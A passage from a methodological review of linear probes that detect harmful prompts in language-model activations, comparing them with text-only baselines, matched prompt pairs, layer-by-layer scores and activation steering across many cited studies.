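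Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. The cleaned prompts fell in the same region as the harmful originals. But such a plot can easily miss a harm direction, because the direction that separates two classes may account for only a tiny part of the total variance, as it did in the example of two clouds in 4,096 dimensions.

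Listing the words a probe scores highest is another way to see what it responds to. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using ten harmful prompts per kind and ten Alpaca prompts as the harmless class. Some of the top words made sense, such as "terrorism" for weapons, but others did not, such as "the", "Halifax" and "Fairfield", which were among the top words for both weapons and data theft. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out prompts and 65% on harmful prompts and maths problems from two other datasets.

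The 55 probes were also nearly parallel. At every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined squared length. Shah and colleagues interpret this as evidence that harmfulness has a simple linear structure. But all the harmful prompts came from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, and a difference in style between the two datasets would also make the probes parallel.

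### Word counts against probes on base models

XSTest removes much of this problem because its safe prompts contain the same alarming words as its unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues tested their probes on the safe prompts, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained its probes on both the safe and unsafe prompts, so a probe that relied on the alarming words alone would have done badly even on the training prompts.

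The text-only baselines are logistic regressions on TF-IDF features, which count how often each term occurs in a prompt and give less weight to terms that occur in most prompts. On groups of prompts left out of training, single words reached an AUROC of 0.679, and adding pairs of adjacent words raised this only to 0.680. Strings of three to five characters did best, at 0.728. Prompt length alone scored 0.508, about chance. The probes on all four base models beat the character baseline in each of the eight groups.

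Tsatsos then tested the same classifiers on OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. The harmless class was 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but the benchmark's moderation labeled safe, and the harmful class was 655 prompts it labeled toxic. The character baseline, again trained on XSTest, had an AUROC of 0.640. In the table, "excess" is the probe's AUROC minus the baseline's.

| Base model | XSTest AUROC | Excess | OR-Bench AUROC | Excess | Toxic prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged |
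|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 | 67% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 | 70% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 | 81% | 29% |

The excess nearly disappeared for Llama-3.1-8B but stayed the same for Qwen2.5-32B. On XSTest alone, the four models look fairly similar.

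The last two columns use the probe's default threshold, a score of zero. The probes flagged a far larger share of the benign prompts here than of ordinary Alpaca instructions (0% to 3%), so they respond to alarming content even when it isn't harmful. They also flagged toxic prompts 1.7 to 2.8 times as often as the benign ones. If the two classes sound equally alarming, the probes must also respond to something other than alarming content.

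The choice of harmless prompts can matter more than the choice of model. When Tsatsos replaced the alarming but harmless prompts with Alpaca instructions, keeping the same models, probes and toxic prompts, AUROC rose to between 0.944 and 0.998. For Llama-3.1-8B, the Alpaca comparison alone would have suggested excellent separability, but AUROC was 0.669 with the alarming prompts.

The threshold that caught 90% on XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Tsatsos attributes this to lower scores on OR-Bench, but part of it may be overfitting. The default threshold of zero caught 59% to 81%, so the 90% threshold must have been well above zero. Catching 90% of new prompts would normally require a threshold below zero. We would expect a much higher one if it was set on the probe's own training prompts, because a probe with thousands of weights pushes their scores far from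 zero. Researchers should set the threshold on prompts that weren't used to train the probe, even if they come from the same dataset.

The text-only baseline probably makes the probes look better than they should, partly because there are few training prompts. A word-count classifier cannot use words that are missing from its training data, and holding out whole groups of prompts makes such words common. The activations for "murder" and "assassinate" are close together, so a probe trained on one can score the other. Some of the probes' advantage over the baseline could therefore come from information about individual words rather than the meaning of the whole request. A researcher can test for this by training a classifier on the average of the model's token vectors from before the first layer. This average contains some information about which words are similar but none about their order.

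The 0.640 measures how well cues from XSTest carry over to OR-Bench, not how well OR-Bench's own wording separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. A text classifier trained on part of OR-Bench might do much better. It wouldn't be a fair comparison for a probe trained on XSTest, but it would show whether wording alone could explain the probe's score.

### Taking away the telltale words

For toxic text, word counts are a strong baseline. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained a word-count classifier on about 5,000 labelled prompts and got an AUROC of 0.904 for toxicity and 0.982 for jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). They also made two harder versions of the test. One left out every test prompt that contained any of the 50 words most useful to the classifier. The other balanced the classes and chose prompts so that the two classes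 had similar vocabulary.

| Label | Test prompts | Word counts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Standard | 0.904 | 0.951 |
| Toxicity | Without the 50 words | 0.751 | 0.969 |
| Toxicity | Matched vocabulary | 0.706 | 0.852 |
| Jailbreaking | Standard | 0.982 | 0.934 |
| Jailbreaking | Matched vocabulary | 0.828 | 0.778 |

For toxicity, the probe's lead over word counts grew from 0.05 to 0.15 once the vocabulary matched, so it must have been using something other than the most obvious words. For jailbreaking, word counts outperformed the probe both before and after matching. Every jailbreaking prompt in the test set contained at least one of the 50 words, so none remained after those words were removed. A high probe score on that dataset would therefore be weak evidence that the probe detects harmful meaning.

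Lee and Kondor's comparison isn't entirely fair. They chose the 50 words because the text classifier relied on them, so removing them was bound to hurt that classifier more than the probe. The probe was also at a disadvantage, because it was trained on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and applied to a 3-billion-parameter one without retraining. On the original model it scored 0.974 for jailbreaking, still no better than word counts. Both models are instruction-tuned, so the results don't carry over directly to base models.

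Lee and Kondor also varied the number of labels. Word counts scored 0.668 for toxicity with 25 labelled prompts, 0.740 with 100 and 0.836 with 500. A text-only baseline trained on a few hundred prompts, like the one for XSTest, may therefore score well below what it could reach with more labels. The probe and the baseline should at least be trained on the same prompts, and if more labels are available, both scores are worth plotting against the number of labels.

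Evidence on other concepts suggests that probes can give the right answer despite misleading words, but that the words still affect them. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed four instruction-tuned models for whether a request requires outside information, some processing, or an action that changes something. On ordinary requests, the probes got all three labels right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time, compared with 83.3% to 86.0% for three text-only baselines. One baseline used sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate network that represent a sentence's meaning, so it was harder to beat than word counts.

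Choo and colleagues then wrote 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong answer. One of them states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests that live data must be looked up, but the answer is already in the request. The probes fell by more than 30 points, to 58–62%, and the baselines fell to 36–39%, so the probes' lead over the best baseline grew from 7–9 points to 20–24. *Structured but Silent* does not test harm probes, which could be easier or harder to mislead.

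*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a similar result for classifying whether a conversation has serious consequences. The best word-count classifier did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets, although both were trained on the same synthetic data.

### Matched pairs

A more direct way to control wording is to write harmful and harmless prompts in pairs. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, built 450 such pairs. Language models drafted a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic and in a similar form, and Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand. For example, a pair might consist of a request to adapt a malicious program for an attack and a request to analyse the same program after a break-in.

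Schwarz computed difference-in-means directions from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts in five instruction-tuned models, then applied them unchanged to a main set of 70 pairs. Two text-only baselines used the same 200 training prompts.

| Classifier | AdvBench against safe XSTest prompts | 70 matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, five models | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Character counts | 0.987 | 0.567 |
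| Word counts | 0.976 | 0.535 |

The baselines show that the first column is not enough evidence that harmful content is separable. On the pairs, word counts did barely better than chance and the probes did clearly better, so the probes had learned something from AdvBench and Alpaca that word counts could not provide.

The pairs also allow a second score, pair ranking, which is the share of pairs in which the harmful request scores higher than its own partner. Schwarz found values of 0.829 to 0.929, all higher than the AUROC for the same model. An invented example shows how the two can differ. Suppose the score is the sum of three parts:

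- an offset that depends on the topic, with a standard deviation of 2 across pairs
- 2 points if the request is harmful
- noise with a standard deviation of 1 for each request

The two requests in a pair share a topic offset, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so pair ranking is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92. Requests from different pairs also differ in topic, which raises the standard deviation to √10 and lowers AUROC to Φ(2/√10) = 0.74. A high pair ranking with a mediocre AUROC suggests that the probe detects the harmful action but that topic strongly affects its score.

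This combination is bad for a filter, which needs one threshold for all topics. At thresholds that Schwarz set on AdvBench, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The same probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, while the probes in *False Sense of Security*, which used a different layer, token position and classifier, flagged 40% to 80% of them. A false-positive rate on XSTest therefore describes one probe at one threshold and doesn't show how much of a representation reflects keywords.

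Matching doesn't remove every verbal cue. When Schwarz trained the word-count classifier on some of the pairs and tested it on the rest, its AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.955. The two kinds of request evidently used different words, perhaps because legitimate requests tended to mention research or authorisation. Classifiers trained on activations from the same pairs scored 0.980 to 0.995 in three models, but a separate comparison found no measurable gain from activations over the text features. So even carefully matched pairs need a text-only baseline trained on the pairs as well as on the original data.

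Scores were much higher with better training data, though other things changed too. In the same three models, Schwarz fitted a difference in means, corrected for how the activations vary within classes, to 3,008 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. Without any training on the pairs, it reached 0.945 to 0.974 on them. The layer, the pooling and the prompt format changed along with the data, so it isn't clear which change raised the scores. A text-only baseline trained on the same collection would show how much of the gain comes from wording. Still, the lower scores with AdvBench and Alpaca can't be due entirely to missing information in the activations.

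If a prompt has two parts and only one has to change, the wording of the other can be held completely fixed. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) examines benchmarks for detecting whether a conversation breaks a written rule. On one, a text classifier given only the rule reached an AUROC above 0.90, because some rules came with mostly one label. Where the same rule appeared once with each label, this classifier had to give both items the same score, so its AUROC was exactly 0.5. Careful labelling doesn't prevent such shortcuts. On another benchmark, labelled by human experts, a word-based classifier scored 0.957 without access to the rule.

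### Measuring the excess over text

For a base model, these results suggest the following procedure.

1. Collect pairs of harmful and harmless requests that share a topic, a form and as many words as possible. Keep both members of a pair on the same side of every split.
2. Train the text-only baselines on exactly the prompts the probe is trained on. Use at least single words, character strings and prompt length, and preferably something that captures similarity between words, such as averaged token vectors or sentence embeddings. Compare the probe with the best of them.
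3. Test both on a second dataset by other authors that contains harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful.
4. Train a text classifier on part of the second dataset too, to see how much its own wording gives away.
5. Report the probe's score, the baseline's score and the difference for each dataset. To get an interval for the difference, resample the test prompts and recompute both scores on each sample, keeping pairs together.

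The last step matters when the two scores are close. For Llama-3.1-8B on OR-Bench, the 95% intervals are 0.642 to 0.694 for the probe and 0.615 to 0.666 for the baseline. The overlap doesn't settle whether the probe is better, because both classifiers scored the same prompts and the uncertainty they share cancels in the difference between their scores.

It also helps to convert the scores to d′ before comparing differences. The three most common outcomes need different readings.

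When the probe and the baseline both score close to 1, the dataset is too easy to show whether the probe detects harm or only words, and a harder one is needed. Schwarz's probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.998 on AdvBench against safe XSTest prompts, and a baseline using character counts scored 0.987. On the matched pairs, the same two classifiers scored 0.701 and 0.567, which is evidence that the probe doesn't only detect words.

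In the second case, a clear excess on the first dataset shrinks on the second. For Llama-3.1-8B's base model, it was 0.18 on XSTest and 0.03 on OR-Bench (1.02 and 0.11 in units of d′). The probe learned something beyond the surface features of XSTest, but most of its advantage was specific to how that dataset was written, so its XSTest score shouldn't count as a measure of how separable harm is in that model. A probe trained on more varied prompts might do better, so the result doesn't show that the model represents harm poorly.

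Among the four base models, the evidence that the score follows harm is strongest for Qwen2.5-32B. Its excess was 0.20 on both datasets, or 1.24 and 0.90 in units of d′, so its activations distinguish the two classes in a way that the text baselines don't capture and that doesn't depend on one team's writing. However, its probe still flagged 29% of the benign prompts that sound harmful.

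## Reading scores layer by layer

Each base-model score above came from a single chosen layer. A layerwise profile repeats the measurement at every layer. For Llama-3.1-8B this takes 33 probes, one on the token embeddings and one on the residual stream after each of the 32 layers. All of them need the same prompts, splits, token position and weight penalty, but each should standardise its own activations because their scale changes with depth. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that the typical size of an activation coordinate in the base model OLMo-2 1B grew from about 0.13 in the early layers to 1.0 in the late ones.

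Four numbers summarise a profile:

- the height of the peak, which is the best score at any layer
- the relative depth of the peak, which is its layer divided by the number of layers
- the width of the plateau, for example the share of layers within 0.02 of the peak
- the score at the embedding layer

The layer where the score peaks is the least reliable of these measures. In OLMo-3 7B, which has 32 layers, the best layer for separating moral from neutral sentences was layer 19 at one pretraining checkpoint and layer 10 at the last. Many layers scored close to 100% by then, and Reblitz-Richardson warns that the best layer changes with the probe's random seed.

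### The gain over the embedding layer

A probe on the averaged embedding-layer vectors can use information about individual words but not about their order. If a later layer scores much higher, it probably contains information the model computed from context. A high peak score alone is weaker evidence of this, because the dataset's vocabulary may account for it.

Two of Reblitz-Richardson's datasets show the difference, with word counts in place of the embedding layer. In the first, the sentences in each pair differ by a single loaded word, such as "betrayed" in place of "greeted". Probes averaged 96% across the layers of OLMo-2 1B, but word counts alone reached 86%. The second dataset keeps the verb and changes a milder word, so that someone lies to "protect" a brother or to "humiliate" him. The best layer reached 86%, compared with 63% for word counts. Probes trained on three kinds of these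 pairs also scored 85% on a fourth kind, compared with 60% for word counts. The second dataset is much better evidence that the model combines the words, even though its peak accuracy is lower.

The embedding score is a useful baseline only if it covers the whole prompt. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) probed the last token in base and chat models from five families. Accuracy was near chance at the embedding layer, close to 80% after one layer and above 95% a few layers later, with similar results for base and chat models. They conclude that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining, and they take the near-chance accuracy at the embedding layer as proof that their classifiers can't overfit.

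Neither conclusion follows. A chat template ends every prompt with the same token, so the last-token embeddings are identical. The question marks in XSTest have the same effect. In a three-way test on ten chat models, the linear classifier scored exactly 0.313 at the embedding layer of every model. One layer later, attention has added information from other words in the prompt. The harmful prompts also came from public benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so style could explain much of the accuracy at later layers. A fairer baseline for a last-token probe is a classifier trained on the average of all the token vectors.

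Such a baseline can be strong. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) trained a linear classifier on embedding-layer vectors from four instruction-tuned models. Its F1 averaged 79 to 85 over eight benchmarks and was 88 to 92 on XSTest. The classifier presumably pools the tokens, since one token's vector could not do this well. Tsatsos's word-count baselines did much worse on XSTest, but they had a few hundred training prompts and no information about which words are similar. A high peak score on XSTest is therefore not enough to show that a probe uses context.

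Some of the gain over the embedding layer may still come from single words, because MLP layers can make a word's properties easier to read without any context. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measured how much each part of a layer adds to the separability of harmful prompts in 36 post-trained checkpoints. Attention increased separability, mostly in the early layers, while the MLPs had almost no effect or slightly reduced it. This is consistent with the gain coming from context, but nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on base models.

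### Early, middle and late layers

Mohammad and Bayazıt also compared layers directly by fitting a regularised Fisher discriminant at each one and taking the cosine between it and the last token's activation. A small network then classified prompts from summaries of these cosines, such as their average and how steadily they rise from layer to layer.

| Average F1 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | OLMo2-7B-Instruct |
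|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding-layer classifier | 79.0 | 81.7 | 84.7 |
| Early third of the layers | 80.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| Middle third | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Late third | 84.9 | 83.8 | 88.0 |
| Last layer only | 84.7 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| Best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| All layers | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

The early layers did no better than the embedding classifier in two of the three models, and the middle and late layers were nearly equal. The range is narrower than it looks, because replacing the fitted directions with random ones still gave scores of 77 to 80.

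Using the last layer lowered the score by less than one point here, but it is still a risky default. The model turns the last layer's activation at the last token directly into its prediction of the next token, so information about harm that doesn't affect that prediction may not be easy to read there. Also, for Llama and Qwen models, the widely used Hugging Face library returns the last layer's activations after a final normalisation but the other layers' activations without it, so the score can jump at the last layer for reasons unrelated to harm.

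The last layer's disadvantage can be larger on unfamiliar data. Shah and colleagues found that probes at almost every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were highly accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets. On HarmBench, which the probes were not trained on, accuracy was high in the intermediate layers and fell towards the first and last layers. The five layers that did best on unfamiliar data were 11, 12, 16, 19 and 24 out of 32. Accuracy on harmless maths problems stayed high at most layers, so probes near the first and last layers mainly erred by missing harmful prompts.

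Wang and colleagues compared only the first, middle and last layers, using probes trained on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca. The share of AdvBench prompts that the probes caught was:

| | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 24.0% | 38.4% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 32.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% |

The middle layer was best in two models, and the last layer was best in one. The threshold could explain these differences, as it could in the earlier tests on AdvBench. All three models are instruction-tuned, as are the models in the other two depth comparisons. Wang and colleagues tested base models, but only at the last layer.

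A score can also rise without the classes becoming more separable. Mohammad and Bayazıt's cosines for harmful prompts start near zero, begin to climb after about layer 8 and exceed 0.4 in the late layers, while those for benign prompts stay near zero on average. If the spread within each class grew at the same rate as the gap between their means, d′ would not change.

The timing of the rise is hard to interpret too. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine first crossed a fixed threshold at layer 7 on average for jailbreaks, the earliest of all, compared with layer 14 for direct harmful requests and layer 19 for social stereotypes. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute this to jailbreaks revealing their intent gradually, but if the direction tracked hidden intent, the cosine should cross the threshold late for disguised requests. We would expect an early crossing if the direction partly tracked the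 distinctive style of jailbreak prompts.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, tracked toxic text in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B (the names of the base releases). They subtracted the layer 0 (embedding) score from each later score and looked for the steepest rise. For toxicity, it came late in both models, at layer 22 of 26 in Gemma and layer 14 of 16 in Llama. For truthfulness, it came at layer 14 in Gemma but layer 1 in Llama, so the depth at which a concept emerges in one model may not hold in another. The scores are dot products with unscaled activations, so larger activations in later layers would raise them even if the classes separated no better.

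### Choosing a layer without inflating the score

Choosing the best layer on the test prompts inflates real scores as well as scores on random labels. Suppose 20 layers form a plateau and each has a true AUROC of 0.90. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts, each estimate has a standard error s of about 0.023. The expected inflation from taking the best is roughly

s × √(1 − ρ) × e

where ρ is the correlation between the layers' errors and e is the expected maximum of that many independent standard normal values, 1.87 for 20 layers. The correlation is high because all the layers score the same prompts. If it is 0.8, the inflation is 0.02, which is more than the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on XSTest. Deeper models also get slightly more of it, because they have more layers to choose from.

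A larger test set mostly removes this inflation. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested probes for harm and related labels on 20 base models, with 36,000 examples per dataset. The same calculation gives an inflation of about 0.001 for a balanced test set of that size.

Reporting only the best layer's score severely inflates results when the test set is very small. Reblitz-Richardson reports the best of 16 layers on six kinds of moral content, with 16 test sentences for each. Before any training, OLMo-2 1B scored between 63% and 75%. If 16 independent layers all guessed at random, the best would score about 72% on average.

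Nested selection avoids the bias by choosing the layer within the training data. Tsatsos did this in each of the eight test rounds on XSTest. At every layer, he fitted a difference-in-means direction on six of the seven training groups and scored it on the seventh, repeating until each group had been held out once. He then trained the logistic probe at the layer with the best average score. For 32 layers, the eight rounds take 1,792 of these quick fits. With more data, one inner loop can be enough. Jiao and Anderson also chose the layer on validation data and scored the test set only once.

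The layers Tsatsos selected varied widely between folds. The last column below uses the median selected layer for all eight folds. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Base model | Layers in the model | Chosen layers | AUROC, nested choice | AUROC, fixed layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 17 to 19 in seven folds, 27 in one | 0.878 | 0.894 (layer 18) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 12 to 23 | 0.908 | 0.889 (layer 17) |
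| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 27 to 45 | 0.899 | 0.891 (layer 40) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 43 in six folds, 29 and 47 in the others | 0.931 | 0.934 (layer 43) |

The folds share most of their training groups, so they would usually select the same layer if one were clearly best. The wide ranges of selected layers suggest that the score profiles are flat, so small changes to the data determine which layer scores highest. The fixed-layer scores support this, as they differ from the nested scores by less than 0.02. However, the choice of fixed layer isn't fully independent of the test data, because each test group influenced it through the other folds. For Llama-3.1-8B, a claim that harm is "represented at layer 17" would be far too precise.

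Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, also provides some evidence against using the last layer. Layer selection picked layer 27 in one of the eight folds. This is the last layer and the only one whose activations are normalised. Using layer 18 for every fold instead raised the mean score by 0.016. The other seven folds moved by at most one layer, and if their scores stayed about the same, the fold that had used layer 27 gained roughly 0.13.

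A classifier can also read all the layers together. Mohammad and Bayazıt's gained 0.8 to 1.3 points over the best single layer this way. Wu and Wei found that a probe on every layer and token overtook a single-layer, last-token probe when it had many labels, but the single-layer probe needed fewer labels to come close to its own best score. With a few hundred prompts, a single layer is probably the safer choice. The profile should also include control accuracy, since accounting for it reversed the ranking of ELMo's two layers.

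### Profiles during pretraining

In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained last-token probes on ToxiGen statements at each of the 32 layers of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter base model, and repeated this for 360 pretraining checkpoints. Accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated. It was highest in the middle layers, peaking around layer 18. The test statements came from a random split and may share vocabulary with the training statements, so the rise could partly reflect vocabulary becoming easier to read from the activations.

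Reblitz-Richardson's two moral datasets help separate vocabulary from context over the course of training. Across 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, mean accuracy passed 70% at step 1,000 for pairs with a loaded word and at about step 5,000 for pairs that depend on context. The best layers for the context-dependent pairs settled at 8 to 10 out of 16. Accuracy on the loaded-word pairs was nearly the same across layers by step 4,000, at about 95%, and changed little in the remaining 32,000 steps.

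When accuracy is this close to its ceiling, Reblitz-Richardson suggests adding random noise to the activations and recording how much it takes to push a trained probe's accuracy below 60%. At step 36,000, this took seven times as much noise in the late layers as in the early ones. After he scaled every layer's activations to the same typical size, the ratio fell to about two, so most of the apparent difference between layers came from the scale of the activations.

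No published study seems to follow a layerwise profile for harmful requests through pretraining. The toxicity and moral results suggest that a middle-layer plateau could appear early in pretraining, but neither study tested harmful requests, which are a different label.

### One score per attention head

A profile can also be more detailed than one score per layer. Each attention head can have its own probe, so a model with 16 layers and 16 heads per layer would have 256 probes. Li and colleagues used the resulting distributions of accuracies to compare their Olmo-1B models. Probing attention outputs may also work slightly better than probing the residual stream. On unfamiliar data, Shah and colleagues' probes scored five points higher when they used each layer's whole attention output.

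The upper tail of this distribution matters most if a steering method changes only the most accurate heads. Suppose two models both have a mean head accuracy of 65%, with a standard deviation of 4 points in one and 6 in the other. If the accuracies are normally distributed, about 2 of the 256 heads exceed 75% in the first model and about 12 in the second. A method that steers ten heads can therefore choose much more accurate ones in the second model. The most accurate heads may not be the best ones to steer, however, and the same is true of layers.

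Noise also fattens the tail. With 200 test texts, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of 3.4 points. If all 256 heads had a true accuracy of 65% and their errors were independent, the best would still score about 74%. Subtracting the noise variance reduces the two standard deviations in the example from 4 to about 2 points and from 6 to about 5. To measure the tail without this bias, a researcher can select the top heads on one half of the held-out texts and report their accuracy on the other half. Several of these heads may carry the same information, so the researcher can also check whether a probe on all of them together does better than a probe on the best one.

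## Measuring the effect of steering

Unlike probing, which only reads activations, steering changes them, which tests whether a direction that separates harmful from harmless text influences what the model writes. The alignment hypothesis of Li and colleagues is also partly about steering. Several studies, mostly of behaviours other than harm, have examined whether better separation goes with stronger steering effects, and their results seem to conflict.

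### Adding a vector to the activations

The most common method is Contrastive Activation Addition. In the version that Braun and colleagues applied to Llama 2 7B Chat, it works as follows:

1. Take a multiple-choice question about a behaviour, such as whether to accept $10 now or $100 in a week. Make one copy that ends with the answer showing the behaviour (here, impatience) and one that ends with the other answer.
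2. Run both copies through the model and record the residual stream at the answer token after layer 13.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first and average over 250 questions. The result is the steering vector s, which equals the difference in means.
4. Give the model new questions without an answer, and replace the activation h at that layer with h + λs. The multiplier λ sets the strength.
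5. Compare the model's preferences between the two answers with and without the vector.

With λ = 1, adding the vector moves the average activation for the other answer exactly onto the average for the behaviour. A negative λ moves activations the opposite way, so to reduce harmful text, a researcher can compute s from harmful and harmless examples and subtract it. Some methods instead steer a set of attention heads, as in the Olmo-1B experiments, using a separate vector for each head computed from that head's outputs.

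The effect of steering also depends on where in the text the vector is added. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) used a prompt that gives the colours of two boxes and asks for the colour of the blue one. They estimated that adding a "green" vector at the word "green", seven tokens before the last token, raises the probability of the answer "green" 3.2 times as much as adding it at the last token.

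### Effect sizes and what to report with them

A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. For a question with two answers, the usual outcome is the difference

m = logit(answer showing the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

Steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits the average m against λ. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5. If the average m rises by 1.5 per unit of λ, each unit multiplies the odds of the behaviour on a typical question by e^1.5, or about 4.5.

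Steering can backfire on many questions even when its average effect is in the intended direction. If the change in m is normally distributed across questions with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, m moves the wrong way on Φ(−0.5) ≈ 31% of them. Braun and colleagues found that steering backfired on about a third of all questions, with shares from 3% to 50% in individual datasets.

Researchers can measure the effect of steering on free text by the change in rated toxicity. They sample several continuations of each opening with and without the vector, score them all with the same classifier and compare the averages. It also helps to compare the share of continuations that score above a fixed threshold, because the average can fall when rude texts become polite even if the worst texts stay the same.

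These effect sizes are hard to interpret without knowing how long the added vector is relative to the activations. Activation scales differ so much between models that a vector of length 10 could overwhelm the activations in Sadeghi and Becker's Llama model but barely change those in their Gemma model.

Random vectors of the same length are the obvious control, but they also affect the output. Shafran and Geva found that the output was only 38% more sensitive to movement along a linear probe than along a random direction, and 90% more sensitive along a difference in means. Estimating this baseline takes several random vectors. The control must also match the size of the change. *Decodability is Not Causality* removed the same number of components in its random control as in its other sets, but removing the random ones flipped only 1% of the model's answers, which makes the baseline very easy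 to beat.

Steering can also damage the model's general performance, raising its next-token loss on ordinary text. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) measured this damage on 50 unrelated prompts using the KL divergence, which measures how far the steered predictions are from the unsteered ones. Dividing the gain in the target answer's probability by this divergence gives the gain per unit of damage.

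Finally, the steered output has to remain coherent. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow the system prompt when the user contradicted it. One setting appeared to raise compliance to 27.6%, but 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops that happened to pass or fail an automatic check. They therefore measured compliance only among genuine answers. This removes the artefact but can leave a small and unusual sample, so the share of excluded outputs should appear with the result.

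### Steering a model that only continues text

A base model can be steered in the same way, but several of these outcomes need adapting. A multiple-choice question works only if the model is likely to answer it. If a base model gives the two answer tokens a combined probability of 1%, the logit difference describes a choice it would almost never make. Worked examples before the question can fix this, and the combined probability shows whether they have. Another option is to compare the log-probabilities of two continuations of the same opening, one harmful and one harmless, that are about equally long.

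Harmful requests are hard to score because a base model may neither answer nor refuse them. It may follow "How do I make a bomb?" with a list of similar questions or an argument on a forum. The steered and unsteered runs therefore need the same frame, such as "Question:" and "Answer:", and raters need a separate category for irrelevant continuations. A vector computed from harmful requests may also change only the topic, so that the model writes a news report about a bombing. A rater who counts mentions of bombs would wrongly record this as an increase in harm.

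Generating toxic text is a better test for a base model, since the model only has to continue an opening. Shafran and Geva tested 50 other concepts the same way, on models whose names match base releases. They steered the models at 14 strengths as they continued 16 neutral openings for up to 50 tokens. A language model then rated the continuations for the concept and for fluency.

The model's original probabilities limit how much steering can change its output. Raising a token's logit by 1 relative to all others increases its probability from 0.1% to 0.3%, or from 30% to 54%. Shafran and Geva found that, at strengths that kept the text fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens already in the model's top 2.5%. Suppression is limited too, because if only 2% of a base model's continuations are toxic, steering can lower the rate by at most two percentage points. A test of suppression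 therefore needs prompts that often lead to toxic text.

### Do better-separated behaviours steer better?

Bhattarai and Alhanai provide the broadest evidence that they do. They used 26 datasets about personas, five about truthfulness and seven about safety, in six instruction-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. They computed the steering vector and the signal-to-noise ratio from half of each dataset, and the slope from the other half. The ratio and the slope correlated at 0.76 over all combinations of dataset, layer and model, and at 0.69 to 0.82 within individual models.

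Separability and steerability could both depend on depth or on the dataset for unrelated reasons, so Bhattarai and Alhanai also computed partial correlations, which subtract the average for each layer or each dataset and correlate what remains. After removing layer averages, the correlation was 0.74, so better-separated datasets tended to be more steerable at the same depth. After removing dataset averages, it was also 0.74, but the rank correlation fell to 0.56.

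The safety datasets, which are the closest to harmful content, had correlations of 0.77 to 0.90 within models. But they contrast safe and unsafe answers to a question, and the safe answer is also the correct one, so their vectors may partly encode correctness. In all 38 datasets, the two classes are different answers to the same questions, not harmful and harmless prompts.

Some of the correlation may also be built in. Steering adds λ times the difference in means, so a dataset with a difference twice as long gets twice the dose at the same λ. For the persona datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai report how the slope correlates with each part of the ratio:

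| Correlation with steerability | Qwen 3 14B | Qwen 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between means | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.60 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| Variance within the classes | −0.24 | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

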